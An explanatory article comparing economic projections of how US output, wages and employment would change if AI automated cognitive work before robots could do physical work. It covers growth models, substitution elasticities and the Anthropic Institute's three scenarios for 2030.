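# Economic growth projections when AI automates cognitive work but not physical work

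## What it means to automate cognitive work but not physical work

Several groups of economists and AI researchers have projected how economic output would change if AI took over the work people do with their minds years or decades before robots could do the rest, and their projections differ widely. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, describes a mild scenario in which AI adds less than half a percentage point to US growth by 2030. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, thinks the US economy would probably expand tenfold once machines do all remote work. Growth would average more than 25 percent a year if that expansion happened within a decade.

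Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, puts US growth at roughly 2 percent a year for the past 150 years. The Anthropic Institute paper, which Jones co-authored, assumes output would grow at the same 2 percent without AI, with 1.67 points coming from rising output per worker and 0.33 from a growing labour force.

Cost is the main reason to expect AI to automate cognitive and physical work at different times. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, report that the price of having AI do a given task, such as generating text, halves about every six months. The price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, halving about every thirteen years. The robotics lag is the time between AI being able to do cognitive work and machines being able to do physical work at competitive cost. Some projections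 specify how long this lag will last, while others, like the Anthropic Institute's, leave robots out and cover a shorter period.

### Where the line falls

Each of these projections requires a boundary between work that AI automates and work that it doesn't, and no official statistic provides one.

Epoch AI draws the boundary at remote work, which it defines as work a person can do entirely from home with digital tools, a computer and an internet connection. To measure it, Epoch AI had the language model GPT-4o label the job tasks in O*NET, a database of occupations sponsored by the US Department of Labor. GPT-4o labeled about 34 percent of the tasks as remote, but the five most important tasks were all remote in only 13 percent of occupations. Automating remote work, on this definition, would therefore mostly remove some of a job's tasks without eliminating the job.

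The better-known figure comes from *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020), published during the pandemic. Dingel and Neiman used whole occupations from the same database and excluded those whose survey answers ruled out working from home, for instance because workers are outdoors every day or spend their time operating vehicles. The remaining occupations made up 37 percent of US jobs and, because they pay better than average, 46 percent of wages. Dingel and Neiman consider the estimate an upper bound because they ignored many features that make working from home difficult but not impossible. When they classified the occupations by hand instead, they got 32 percent of jobs and 42 percent of wages.

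The 34 and 37 percent figures don't confirm each other, because one counts tasks and the other counts jobs. For whole jobs, Epoch AI's method gives a figure closer to 13 percent. Epoch AI attributes the gap between the two job estimates to people in 2020 accepting remote versions of services, such as doctor's appointments by video, that they would not ordinarily have thought good enough.

Korinek and colleagues classify work by occupation, regardless of where the work happens. Their cognitive group contains twelve of the 22 major groups in the official US classification, covering management, the professions, sales and office work. The remaining ten include construction, production, transport, food preparation and healthcare support. The cognitive group employs 62.4 percent of US workers. In the model, AI can never affect more than this share, and it affects far less by 2030. They acknowledge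 that any two-way split is a simplification.

Kording and Marinescu define "intelligence" tasks as those people can do virtually. Any task that requires presence is physical, however much thought it takes. This is hard to measure, so they use proxies. In US surveys, 29.6 percent of workers need to use their feet or legs and 34 percent do no keyboarding; manual occupations account for 44 percent of jobs and 30 percent of earnings. They settle on classing 30 percent of workers as physical. The proxies probably miss much skilled in-person work, since labour statistics do not class surgery as a manual occupation and most teachers presumably type. The definition differs from the older split between manual and cognitive jobs by counting such work as physical.

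Whether surgeons and classroom teachers count as cognitive workers depends on the definition. Korinek and colleagues count both as cognitive, because their twelve groups include healthcare practitioners and educators. Kording and Marinescu count both as physical, and give surgery and classroom teaching as examples. Dingel and Neiman separate them. By their measure, only 5 percent of healthcare practitioners can work from home, but 98 percent of teachers can, which seemed reasonable in April 2020, when schools were closed. Reclassifying the country's 8.8 million teachers as unable to work from home would lower the share of jobs that can be done remotely from 37 percent by about six points. Epoch AI's task-by-task approach would split each job, counting the surgeon's paperwork as remote work but not the operation.

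Driving a taxi is physical work under every definition, and a self-driving taxi counts as a robot here, no matter how much of its cost is software.

The phrase "AI automates all cognitive work" therefore describes different events in different papers. Under Epoch AI's definition of cognitive work, it could happen without any robots. The Anthropic Institute's definition includes work in operating theatres and primary-school classrooms, so automating all of it would require some of the robotics that the scenario excludes.

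These estimates differ less when expressed as the share of national income that cognitive work earns, which is the measure a growth model uses. Korinek and colleagues put labour's share of income at 60 percent. At that share, Dingel and Neiman's 46 percent of wages is about 28 percent of all income, and the Anthropic Institute's 62.4 percent, which the model treats as a share of wages as well as of jobs, is about 37 percent. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) give labour two thirds of GDP and assume, without measuring it, that half of that is cognitive, which makes cognitive work's share one third.

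### Tasks and the elasticity of substitution

Most of the projections describe the economy as a collection of tasks, which are the separate things a job consists of, such as checking an invoice or stacking a shelf. Either a worker or a machine can do a task, and firms pick whichever is cheaper. Automation is the switch from worker to machine. People and machines therefore compete to do the same task, but automating one task may not reduce the need for another. A house needs both drawings and bricklaying, and if architects' drawings became free, the builder would still have to lay the same number of bricks.

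The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. If cognitive work becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to physical work, firms use more of it, and the ratio of cognitive to physical work rises by σ percent. When σ is below 1, the extra quantity does not make up for the lower price, so cognitive work's share of total spending falls. Economists then call the two kinds of work complements. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and the cheaper kind's share grows.

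Automating a sector can shrink or grow its share of the economy, and Epoch AI gives a historical example of each. Machines made American farming so productive that agriculture is now only 1 or 2 percent of GDP, while British textiles grew into a central part of the economy after powered looms and spinning machines made cloth cheap. Cognitive work could follow either pattern.

The usual way to write this down is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. Let C be the quantity of cognitive work and P the quantity of everything else that goes into production, each in units that make today's amount equal to 1. Let s be the share of income that cognitive work earns today. If markets pay each input what it adds to output, then output Y, which also equals 1 today, is

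Y = [s × C^ρ + (1 − s) × P^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

When σ = 0.5, the exponent ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to Y = 1 / (s/C + (1 − s)/P). When σ = 1, ρ is zero and the formula is undefined, so we use its limit, Y = C^s × P^(1−s).

The papers use quite different values of σ. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3, Korinek and colleagues at 0.5, and Kording and Marinescu at 0.6, while Epoch AI calculates one case at 0.5 and another at 10. These values are not exactly comparable, because the first two papers apply σ to all tasks and the other two apply it only between the two broad kinds of work.

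### The output ceiling

Now let AI supply cognitive work without limit while everything else stays as it is, so that C goes to infinity and P remains 1. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and a very large number raised to a negative power is close to zero. The cognitive term drops out of the bracket. What remains is (1 − s) raised to the power 1/ρ, so the highest output the economy can reach, as a multiple of today's, is

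(1 − s)^(σ/(σ − 1)).

At σ = 0.5, the exponent is −1 and the ceiling on output is 1/(1 − s). If cognitive work accounts for a third of income, the ceiling is 1.5, so unlimited cognitive work would raise output by 50%. Most of that gain comes from the first tenfold increase in cognitive work, which raises output to 1.43 times today's level. A hundredfold increase raises it to 1.49 times.

Jones and Tonetti derive the same expression by dividing all tasks into those that machines perform with infinite productivity and those whose productivity does not change. They describe tasks in such an economy as "weak links", because if every task but one were infinitely plentiful, the remaining task would still limit output. An income share measures how much of the economy the unchanged tasks make up, and σ determines how severely they limit output.

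The ceiling for each of the three income shares given above, as a multiple of today's output, comes out as follows.

| σ | Cognitive share 27.6% | Cognitive share 33.3% | Cognitive share 37.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.15 | 1.19 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| 0.75 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 38 | 68 |
| 1 or more | no ceiling | no ceiling | no ceiling |

(Jones and Tonetti print 1.18 where the table has 1.19.) At low values of σ, the definition of cognitive work hardly matters. Moving surgeons and teachers between the cognitive and physical categories changes the answer by a few percent. Near σ = 1 the definition matters a great deal, but the value of σ matters far more.

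An economy where cognitive work has a one-third share shows why the ceiling disappears at σ = 1. If cognitive work increases a thousandfold, output rises to 1.5 times its original level at σ = 0.5, 10 times at σ = 1 (the cube root of a thousand), and about 126 times at σ = 2. If cognitive work increases another thousandfold, output barely changes at σ = 0.5, but it reaches 100 times its original level at σ = 1 and more than 100,000 times at σ = 2. Output remains finite in practice, but in the last two cases only the supply of AI work limits it, whereas at σ = 0.5 the supply of physical work does.

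Holding everything else fixed is a strong assumption. P includes the workers in physical jobs, along with buildings, vehicles and machines, and under this production function the ceiling is proportional to P. The ceiling therefore rises when displaced office workers retrain as electricians, when firms invest in factories and, eventually, when robots add to physical capacity. The formula is best read as a limit that holds until physical capacity has had time to grow.

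### Level gains and growth rates

A ceiling of 1.5 limits how large the economy can get, but it doesn't specify when the economy gets there or how fast it grows. Converting a level gain (a one-time rise in output) into a growth rate requires an assumption about how long the gain takes.

A doubling of output adds about 7 percent a year to growth if it takes ten years and 2.3 percent if it takes thirty. The 50 percent gain in the example above adds 4.1 percent a year over ten years and 1.4 percent over thirty. Once the gain is complete, growth returns to whatever it would otherwise have been. Epoch AI calculates that output would double in the cautious case and rise more than tenfold in the optimistic one. Its headline growth rates of "over 7 percent" and "over 25 percent" assume that these gains take a decade, and they too would be temporary. A tenfold rise spread over thirty years would add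 8 percent a year.

The cumulative gain in GDP and the annual growth rate are easy to confuse when a paper reports both. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 32 percent above the no-AI path, and GDP growth reaches 15 percent a year by then. The 32 percent is the total gain by 2030, while the 15 percent is the growth rate after a steep rise and is not a guide to growth in the 2030s.

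AI could also raise growth more durably by speeding up the discovery of new ideas, but Korinek and colleagues find only a small effect. They assume that research spending on any given date is the same share of GDP with or without AI, so an economy made 5 percent larger by AI does 5 percent more research. That raises the growth of total factor productivity (output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain) from 1.00 percent a year to at most 1.05 percent. The increase fades over time because, in their model, each new idea is harder to find than the last. They leave out some of the feedback from research to automation, and describe their innovation effects as likely a lower bound.

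*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines "explosive growth" as a year in which world output exceeds 130 percent of its previous peak. Using the previous peak as the baseline excludes rebounds from disasters. Growth of 30 percent a year doubles output in a little over two and a half years and is about ten times the normal rate in rich economies. Some authors use a threshold of 20 percent.

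By the 30 percent standard, neither the 15 percent annual growth in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario nor a tenfold rise spread evenly over ten years is explosive. The same tenfold rise over eight years would be, at 33 percent a year. Both projections are for the United States, while the standard is for the world. Jones and Tonetti use "explosive" in a mathematical sense, for a path on which income becomes infinite in finite time. Growth on such a path can remain fairly modest for decades. In their faster simulation, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need human labour, yet growth in 2040 is still just under 10 percent a year.

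## Forecasts based on the tasks AI can already do

The lowest projections come from economists who start with the tasks AI could already do when they wrote. They estimate how much cheaper AI makes those tasks and scale up the savings to the whole economy, usually over ten years.

### Acemoglu's calculation

The method relies on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Under this theorem, when productivity improves a little in one activity, the productivity of the whole economy rises in proportion to that activity's share of GDP. If an activity makes up 5 percent of GDP and becomes 10 percent cheaper, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by about 0.5 percent. A forecaster who accepts this needs to estimate only the share of the economy that AI affects and the average cost saving there.

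Daron Acemoglu of MIT applied the theorem to AI in a paper he first circulated in 2024. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, multiplied four numbers:

- AI could do about 20 percent of the economy's tasks.
- Using it would pay, within ten years, in 23 percent of those tasks. This figure comes from a study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and colleagues, who compared the cost of automating a task with the wages it would save.
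- Where firms use AI, labour costs fall by 27 percent. This is the average of two experiments, in customer service (14 percent) and professional writing (40 percent).
- Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of those tasks, about 53 percent.

The product is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.53 = 0.0066, so TFP is 0.66 percent higher after ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year. Acemoglu then lowered the total to 0.53 percent because he expected many later tasks to be harder for AI to learn than those in the experiments.

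Bottlenecks hardly matter to this calculation because it covers only small changes. In the earlier example, where cognitive work earns a third of income, a 30 percent increase in cognitive work raises output by 8.3 percent if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and by 9.6 percent if it is 2. A thousandfold increase multiplies output by 1.5 in the first case and by 126 in the second. Anyone who expects AI's effect to be small can therefore use Hulten's theorem, which omits the elasticity.

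### Where physical tasks go

Acemoglu's 20 percent comes from *GPTs are GPTs*, for which Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) collected ratings of the job tasks in the O*NET database. They asked raters to imagine a worker who has a language model and a laptop but no other physical tools. A task counted as exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes. In one example from the instructions, an inspector's job of adjusting, cleaning or repairing faulty products is labeled "no exposure" because more than half of it is done by hand. The ratings show no exposed tasks in 34 occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons and roof bolters.

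Acemoglu used a companion scale from the same project, which grades how much of a task AI could complete. Most physical work scores at or near zero on this scale, so he did not need a rule to exclude it. He did not calculate a version that includes robots.

The same is true of the forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a policy research group at the University of Pennsylvania. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) estimated that AI could do 75.5 percent of the work in office support, 8.9 percent in construction and 2.6 percent in cleaning and grounds maintenance. These figures are scores, and the forecast has no separate assumption about robots and no variant that adds them.

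Arnon kept Acemoglu's formula and his 23 percent figure, but put the exposed share of the economy at 40 percent. Most of the difference comes from tasks of which AI could do between 50 and 90 percent, which score 0.5 on the scale. Acemoglu read that score as half the task and left these tasks out, while Arnon used the original definition and counted them at 70 percent. Raising the exposed share from 20 to 40 percent in Acemoglu's calculation would give 1.3 percent over ten years.

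Arnon also assumed that the labour saving would rise from 25 to 40 percent over the coming decades and that adoption would be gradual. In this projection, AI raises TFP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075. Its contribution to growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032, then fades as firms run out of new tasks where adopting AI is profitable. After that, growth stays just under 0.04 percentage points higher, because the sectors that use AI most were already growing faster and come to make up more of the economy.

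### The OECD and Goldman Sachs estimates

Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, made higher estimates. In *Miracle or Myth?*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth over ten years, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. According to their slides on the paper (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2025), they assumed that AI makes a task 30 percent more productive and that either 23 or 40 percent of firms adopt it within the decade. The lower adoption rate matches that of electricity, and the higher one matches that of computers and the internet.

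They also treated the 30 percent as a saving on both labour and capital, because a programmer who finishes early frees the computer and the office too. They therefore did not scale the gain down by labour's share of cost, and that choice alone nearly doubles the result compared with Acemoglu's treatment. If a third of tasks are exposed and 23 percent of firms adopt, multiplying these shares by the 30 percent saving gives a gain of 2.3 percent over ten years. With half of tasks exposed and 40 percent adoption, the gain is 6 percent. As annual rates, these are close to the two ends of the published range.

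The OECD model partly accounts for bottlenecks by including the Baumol effect. The products of the fastest-improving sectors become cheap, so those sectors shrink as a share of the economy and slower sectors make up more of it. In US computer and electronics manufacturing, for example, total factor productivity rose by around 800 percent between 1995 and 2007, while the sector's share of output fell from 2.2 to 1.7 percent. In the model, the effect slows growth more when labour and capital can't move between sectors.

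Physical tasks again score low in the main scenarios, which use the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. One further scenario adds robots by extending exposure to include physical tasks, based on the share of a sector's occupations that rank in the top third for routine manual work. It keeps the 30 percent gain and 40 percent adoption. The overall gains are larger because they now include farms, building sites and kitchens. But this scenario also has no robotics lag, because it assumes that robots spread as fast as software, within the same ten years.

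The best-known high estimate comes from the bank Goldman Sachs. In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues (2023) estimated that generative AI could add just under 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for ten years. They assumed that AI cannot automate occupations whose workers spend a significant share of their time outdoors or doing physical labour. When they relaxed that assumption by letting AI work with robots, the share of US work exposed to automation rose from 25 to 35 percent, but they did not estimate growth for that case.

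The quarter of work exposed to AI is not much more than Acemoglu's fifth, so exposure explains very little of the gap. The difference between TFP and labour productivity also explains little, since converting Acemoglu's figure at the OECD's ratio gives only about 0.1 points a year. Hatzius and colleagues applied AI's benefits much more widely. In their baseline, 63 percent of workers keep their jobs and become more productive, in line with studies of firms that had adopted AI, which generally found gains of 2 to 3 points a year. Another 7 percent lose their jobs and mostly find slightly less productive ones. The estimate would still be 1.2 points if nobody were displaced, so it depends mostly on the firm studies. Those studies date from 2019 to 2022, before ChatGPT was in general use, and cover early adopters, who probably had the most to gain.

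The decade in Goldman Sachs's forecast has no fixed start date, because it begins when about half of businesses use generative AI. Hatzius and colleagues note that the productivity booms from the electric motor and the personal computer began about 20 years after those technologies were invented.

| Estimate | Work exposed to AI | Extra growth, points a year | Physical tasks | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
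| Acemoglu | 20% | 0.07 (TFP) | score near zero | none |
| Arnon | 40% | up to 0.2 (TFP) | score low | none |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2024 | differs by sector | 0.25–0.6 (TFP) | score low in main scenarios | one extra scenario |
| Hatzius and colleagues | 25% | 1.5 (labour productivity) | excluded by assumption | raise exposure to 35%, no growth figure |

These forecasts therefore leave out robots. In a ten-year forecast, that amounts to assuming a robotics lag of at least ten years, but none of the forecasters estimates the lag or defends a figure for it.

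### Fixed capabilities and slow adoption

The main objection to these forecasts is that they assume AI's abilities will stay close to what they were when the forecasts were made. Eloundou and colleagues instructed their raters to consider a model that can take in 2,000 words and has no information about the past year unless the user provides it. Models passed both limits long ago. A looser version of the ratings allows for extra software, but only software built on the language models of 2023.

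Acemoglu's formula can show how much this matters. Suppose AI could do everything in the occupations that Korinek and colleagues class as cognitive, which earn 62.4 percent of wages. With his other three numbers unchanged, TFP would rise by 2.1 percent in ten years, still only about 0.2 points a year. Raising adoption from 23 to 60 percent brings the total to 5.4 percent. If AI also replaced the labour in those tasks entirely, instead of saving 27 percent of it, the total would be about 20 percent, or 1.8 points a year. (At that size Hulten's theorem is no longer reliable, because shares of spending shift as prices fall, and σ matters again.)

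Of the three changes, the larger saving has the biggest effect, multiplying the total by 3.7, compared with 3.1 for the wider range of tasks and 2.6 for faster adoption. Acemoglu's 27 percent comes from experiments in which AI helped people do their jobs. Such experiments can't measure what a firm saves when AI does the job alone.

The defence of these forecasts is that adoption is slow and ten years is a short time. Ten years after usable versions appeared, 23 percent of US firms had electricity and about 40 percent had computers or the internet. To use AI in its core business, a firm also has to reorganise its data, retrain staff and adopt new procedures, and a more capable model does not make these changes by itself. I find this argument persuasive for the next few years, but less so for the whole decade.

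The 23 percent that Acemoglu and Arnon use depends on the cost of automation. In *AI Meets Trade*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that the quality-adjusted cost of AI models fell by about 80 percent in two years. Newer technologies also spread faster than older ones; mobile phones, for example, reached 60 percent of individuals in ten years.

Critics also object to what the formula leaves out. The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole macroeconomic effect but omits the most important ways AI could affect the economy. Goldman's economists made a similar argument in a 2024 reply to him. According to *Goldman sees significant economic upside from AI adoption*, they agreed that automating many exposed tasks may not be cost-effective within ten years, but said that workers moving to new jobs and the creation of new tasks have historically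 been main sources of growth. Arnon acknowledges that his own projection omits new products, new tasks and any effect on innovation.

### Revisions and the productivity figures so far

The forecasters who published estimates in 2023 and 2024 have since published newer ones, except Acemoglu, whose 2025 journal version keeps the same method. Goldman Sachs left the 1.5 points out of its baseline forecasts from the start. In October 2023 it added a much smaller boost to US GDP growth, of 0.1 points in 2027 rising to 0.4 points in 2034, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman Lifts US, Global Long-Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost* (2023).

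OECD economists have raised their estimates. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) estimated that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the most exposed countries, including the United States. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) raised the top of their range for US TFP growth to 0.9 points.

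Faster adoption accounts for at least part of the increase. In *AI Meets Trade*, adoption in leading countries reaches about 30 percent by 2034 if AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, and 60 percent if it spreads as fast as mobile phones. Business use of AI grew by about half between 2024 and 2025 in both the United States and the European Union, a pace that would lead to the higher figure if it continued along the usual adoption curve. *AI Meets Trade* keeps the 30 percent gain per task and the ratings based on 2023 models, but drops the robot scenario. Filippucci and colleagues explain that it is still uncertain whether generative AI will soon lead to breakthroughs in robotics, and how much those would add.

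Official US forecasts remain near the bottom of the range. The Congressional Budget Office assumed in February 2026 that AI would add 0.1 points a year to TFP growth over the next decade, according to Third Way's *How will AI impact the federal budget*. Korinek and colleagues' mild scenario is also near the low end.

Productivity statistics are not yet much help in judging these forecasts. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (May 2026) puts US productivity growth over the last decade at 1.8 percent a year and calls 2.5 percent a big step up. Most of that decade came before generative AI, so the average is a weak test of the forecasts. A boost of 1.5 percentage points would nearly double the rate and be hard to miss, but no one forecast that it would arrive by now.

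The low estimates imply a tiny effect so far. In 2024 about 4 percent of US firms used AI in their core business. If a third of tasks are exposed and AI makes them 30 percent more productive, that much use would have raised TFP by 0.4 percent in total. Arnon estimated that AI contributed 0.01 percentage points to growth in 2025, which is far too small to detect in the data. He found that employment in jobs AI could do entirely was 0.75 percent lower in 2024 than in 2021, but these make up only about 1 percent of all jobs.

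Growth data from the next few years will do little to show which forecast is more accurate, because the forecasts don't clearly diverge until the 2030s. For 2027, Goldman Sachs expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points to growth and Arnon expects 0.09. In the 2030s, Goldman's figure rises to 0.4 and Arnon's peaks at 0.2.

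## The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios for 2030

Acemoglu's formula multiplies four numbers, and the forecasters who used it kept most of them close to what AI could do in 2023. In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues published a model built around nearly the same formula, but they let the numbers rise over time. They project the US economy to 2030 under three scenarios, called modest, substantial and extreme change. In all three, AI affects only cognitive occupations. They say they stopped at 2030 mainly because the model leaves out rapid advances in robotics.

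The authors say the scenarios are not predictions and attach no probabilities to them, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Warns AI Could Transform US Economy by 2030* reported the extreme scenario's GDP of $44 trillion as a projection. The authors work with or for Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in how people see AI's economic potential. They write that their views are not necessarily the company's.

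### The five inputs

The model divides each task, such as reviewing contracts, into instances, such as one contract. Five inputs describe what AI does to them:

- Tasks affected: the share of all work people do, weighted by pay, that AI can do or help with.
- Diffusion: the share of instances of those tasks for which firms use AI. Some contracts go through AI and others don't.
- Gain per task: how much more productive AI makes each instance it touches.
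- Share automated: the fraction of those instances that AI completes alone. In the rest, it helps a worker.
- New tasks: how many new tasks for cognitive workers appear for each task that AI automates.

| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Work done with AI (the product of the two) | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
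| Gain per task, in logs | 0.30–0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| The same gain as a percentage | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share automated | 50–90% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per automated task | 0–0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The last two inputs differ between the scenarios but stay constant over time, so the mid-2026 column shows their range.

Some of the starting values come from data on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The 14 percent figure is the share of work time spent on tasks for which people already make significant use of Claude. Korinek and colleagues consider it conservative because it gives assistive use half weight and leaves out tasks with little use. They based the starting value for diffusion on Census Bureau surveys, in which 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025, but set the value lower because firms that use AI do so for few of their tasks. The starting gains reflect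 field trials and results at leading firms, and are about a quarter of the gain that Anthropic researchers estimated from conversations with Claude.

The 2030 values are assumptions, although some have historical reference points. In the four decades after 1947, new tasks appeared roughly as fast as machines took over old ones. Between 1987 and 2017, they appeared about half as fast, the same ratio as in the modest scenario. The extreme scenario assumes that no new tasks appear.

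The extreme scenario's first input is that AI can affect half of all work, measured by pay, which is close to the most it could affect without robots. Dingel and Neiman found that jobs people could do entirely from home earned 46 percent of US wages. The scenario's figure can be higher because jobs that can't be done from home, such as surgeon or electrician, also involve paperwork.

### From productivity to output

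In the substantial scenario, AI affects 30 percent of tasks by 2030, firms use it for 40 percent of the instances, and the gain on each is 0.45 in logs. Labour earns 60 percent of income. The rise in total factor productivity is therefore

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032,

or about 3 percent. The exact solution of the model is slightly lower, at 2.9 percent, because Hulten's theorem holds only approximately for changes of this size.

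This is about five times Acemoglu's 0.66 percent, in half the time. The difference comes from all four inputs, each of which is somewhat higher than his. In the modest scenario, the same multiplication gives 0.7 percent, almost the same as Acemoglu's result.

The formula doesn't include the share automated, because a contract review that costs a third less saves the same amount whether a lawyer works faster or a computer does the job alone. But that share affects how much capital the economy needs and who receives the income. When AI takes over a task completely, the owners of capital receive what firms used to pay workers for it, minus what the firms save.

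Firms respond to automation by investing, which also raises GDP. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock in 2030 is 13.8 percent larger than it would be without AI. That extra capital is the main reason a 3 percent rise in productivity becomes an 8.3 percent rise in output.

| Result in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, percent a year | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
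| GDP, percent above the no-AI path | 0 | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 |
| TFP, percent above the no-AI path | 0 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 13.4 |
| Capital stock, percent above the no-AI path | 0 | 2.3 | 13.8 | 56.3 |
| Cognitive wages, percent relative to the no-AI path | 0 | +0.4 | −0.3 | −11.5 |
| Other wages, percent relative to the no-AI path | 0 | +1.1 | +5.9 | +33.6 |
| Labour's share of income, percent | 60.0 | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |
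| Cognitive employment, percent change since mid-2026 | 0 | −0.5 | −3.9 | −21.5 |
| Unemployment, percent | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |

The growth rates are changes in logarithms over the twelve months to the start of 2030, which slightly understate ordinary percentage growth when rates are high. The extreme scenario's 15.4 percent would appear in the national accounts as about 16.6 percent. Even the substantial scenario's 5.4 percent is faster than the best year of the 1990s internet boom, when the US economy grew 4.7 percent.

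Wages diverge because physical work is the bottleneck. As AI makes designs, permits and legal work cheap, demand rises for the construction workers who turn them into buildings. Few extra workers are available, so their pay rises by a third in the extreme scenario. Cognitive workers face the opposite situation, with many people competing for fewer jobs. Labour's share of GDP falls from 60 to 45 percent, but GDP is a third larger, so workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. All of the extra GDP therefore goes to the owners of capital, whose income is 81 percent higher.

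### How output can grow 15 percent a year without robots

The model's elasticity of substitution of 0.5 implies a low ceiling on output. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30 percent of the work people used to do. That work earns 18 percent of all income, so automating it can raise output by at most 22 percent (1/0.82), however productive AI becomes at it. Yet output rises by 32 percent in the scenario, even though AI only slightly more than doubles productivity in the tasks it is used for. The additional growth has to come from inputs that the ceiling formula holds fixed.

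Capital is the most important of these. The assumed supply elasticity is 3, so the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in its rental price. Automation raises demand for capital so much that the net return rises from 6.5 to 8.3 percent a year, and the stock of machines, buildings and computers ends up 56 percent above the no-AI path. Roughly, the extra capital raises output by 24 percent, higher productivity raises it by 13 percent, and unemployment lowers it by 5 percent.

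Without extra capital, the model's equations put GDP only about 5 percent above the no-AI path, even if every displaced worker found a new job at once. AI that works alone runs on computers, which count as capital. If the total capital stock can't grow, automated work has to take capital from other uses, and firms would hand some of the automated tasks back to people. The ceiling formula leaves out this cost because it treats the AI's work as free.

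Workers also move into physical jobs, but slow switching limits how much this adds to GDP by 2030. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026) reports that in the extreme scenario, nearly 14 percent of all workers lose their jobs to AI and fewer than half of them find new ones. The model gives unemployed cognitive workers a low chance of moving into other occupations, since a software engineer can't quickly become an electrician. If everyone could switch immediately, GDP would be about 44 percent above the no-AI path instead of 32 percent.

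Finally, nearly half of the scenario's addition to GDP comes in its last twelve months. The share of tasks affected and the rate of diffusion both follow S-shaped curves that are steepest around 2029, and the model multiplies the two. The share of work done with AI rises from about 17 percent at the start of 2029 to 30 percent a year later, while the gain on each task also increases. By the end, AI is doing almost half of all cognitive work, and the model includes no other kind of work for it to take over.

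### Different assumptions about capital and wages

Korinek and colleagues reran the model with other values for the elasticity of capital supply, which is not a measured quantity and does not vary between the scenarios.

| Supply elasticity of capital | GDP, substantial | GDP, extreme | Average wage, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6.4% | +21.3% | −9.2% |
| 3 (baseline) | +8.3% | +32.4% | +9.7% |
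| 6 | +9.1% | +37.2% | +18.3% |
| unlimited | +10.0% | +43.3% | +30.1% |

All figures are for 2030, relative to a path without AI. When capital is scarce, its owners capture most of the gains and the average wage falls. When capital is plentiful, workers benefit from more machines and computers to work with.

The baseline value of 3 is half of a long-run estimate by Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo. In their model, capital takes decades to adjust fully. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply, but they argue that automated cognitive work mostly needs computing equipment, which firms can build in a year or two and finance from anywhere in the world.

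That defence is hard to accept for the extreme scenario. The model starts with a capital stock worth 3.5 years of GDP, so a stock 56 percent larger means extra capital worth nearly two years of GDP, or about $65 trillion. The economy would have to add this in three and a half years, on top of its ordinary investment. The extra capital equals roughly half of the country's output over that period. Foreign investors could pay for some of it, but only on an unprecedented scale. The model doesn't include households' saving decisions, so it can't show whether enough saving would be available. Even at an elasticity of 1, the extra capital is worth more than a year's GDP.

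The substantial scenario is less demanding than the extreme one, but it still needs extra capital worth about half a year's GDP. It also depends less on the elasticity. Its GDP gain stays between 6.4 and 10 percent across the table, while the extreme scenario's gain doubles.

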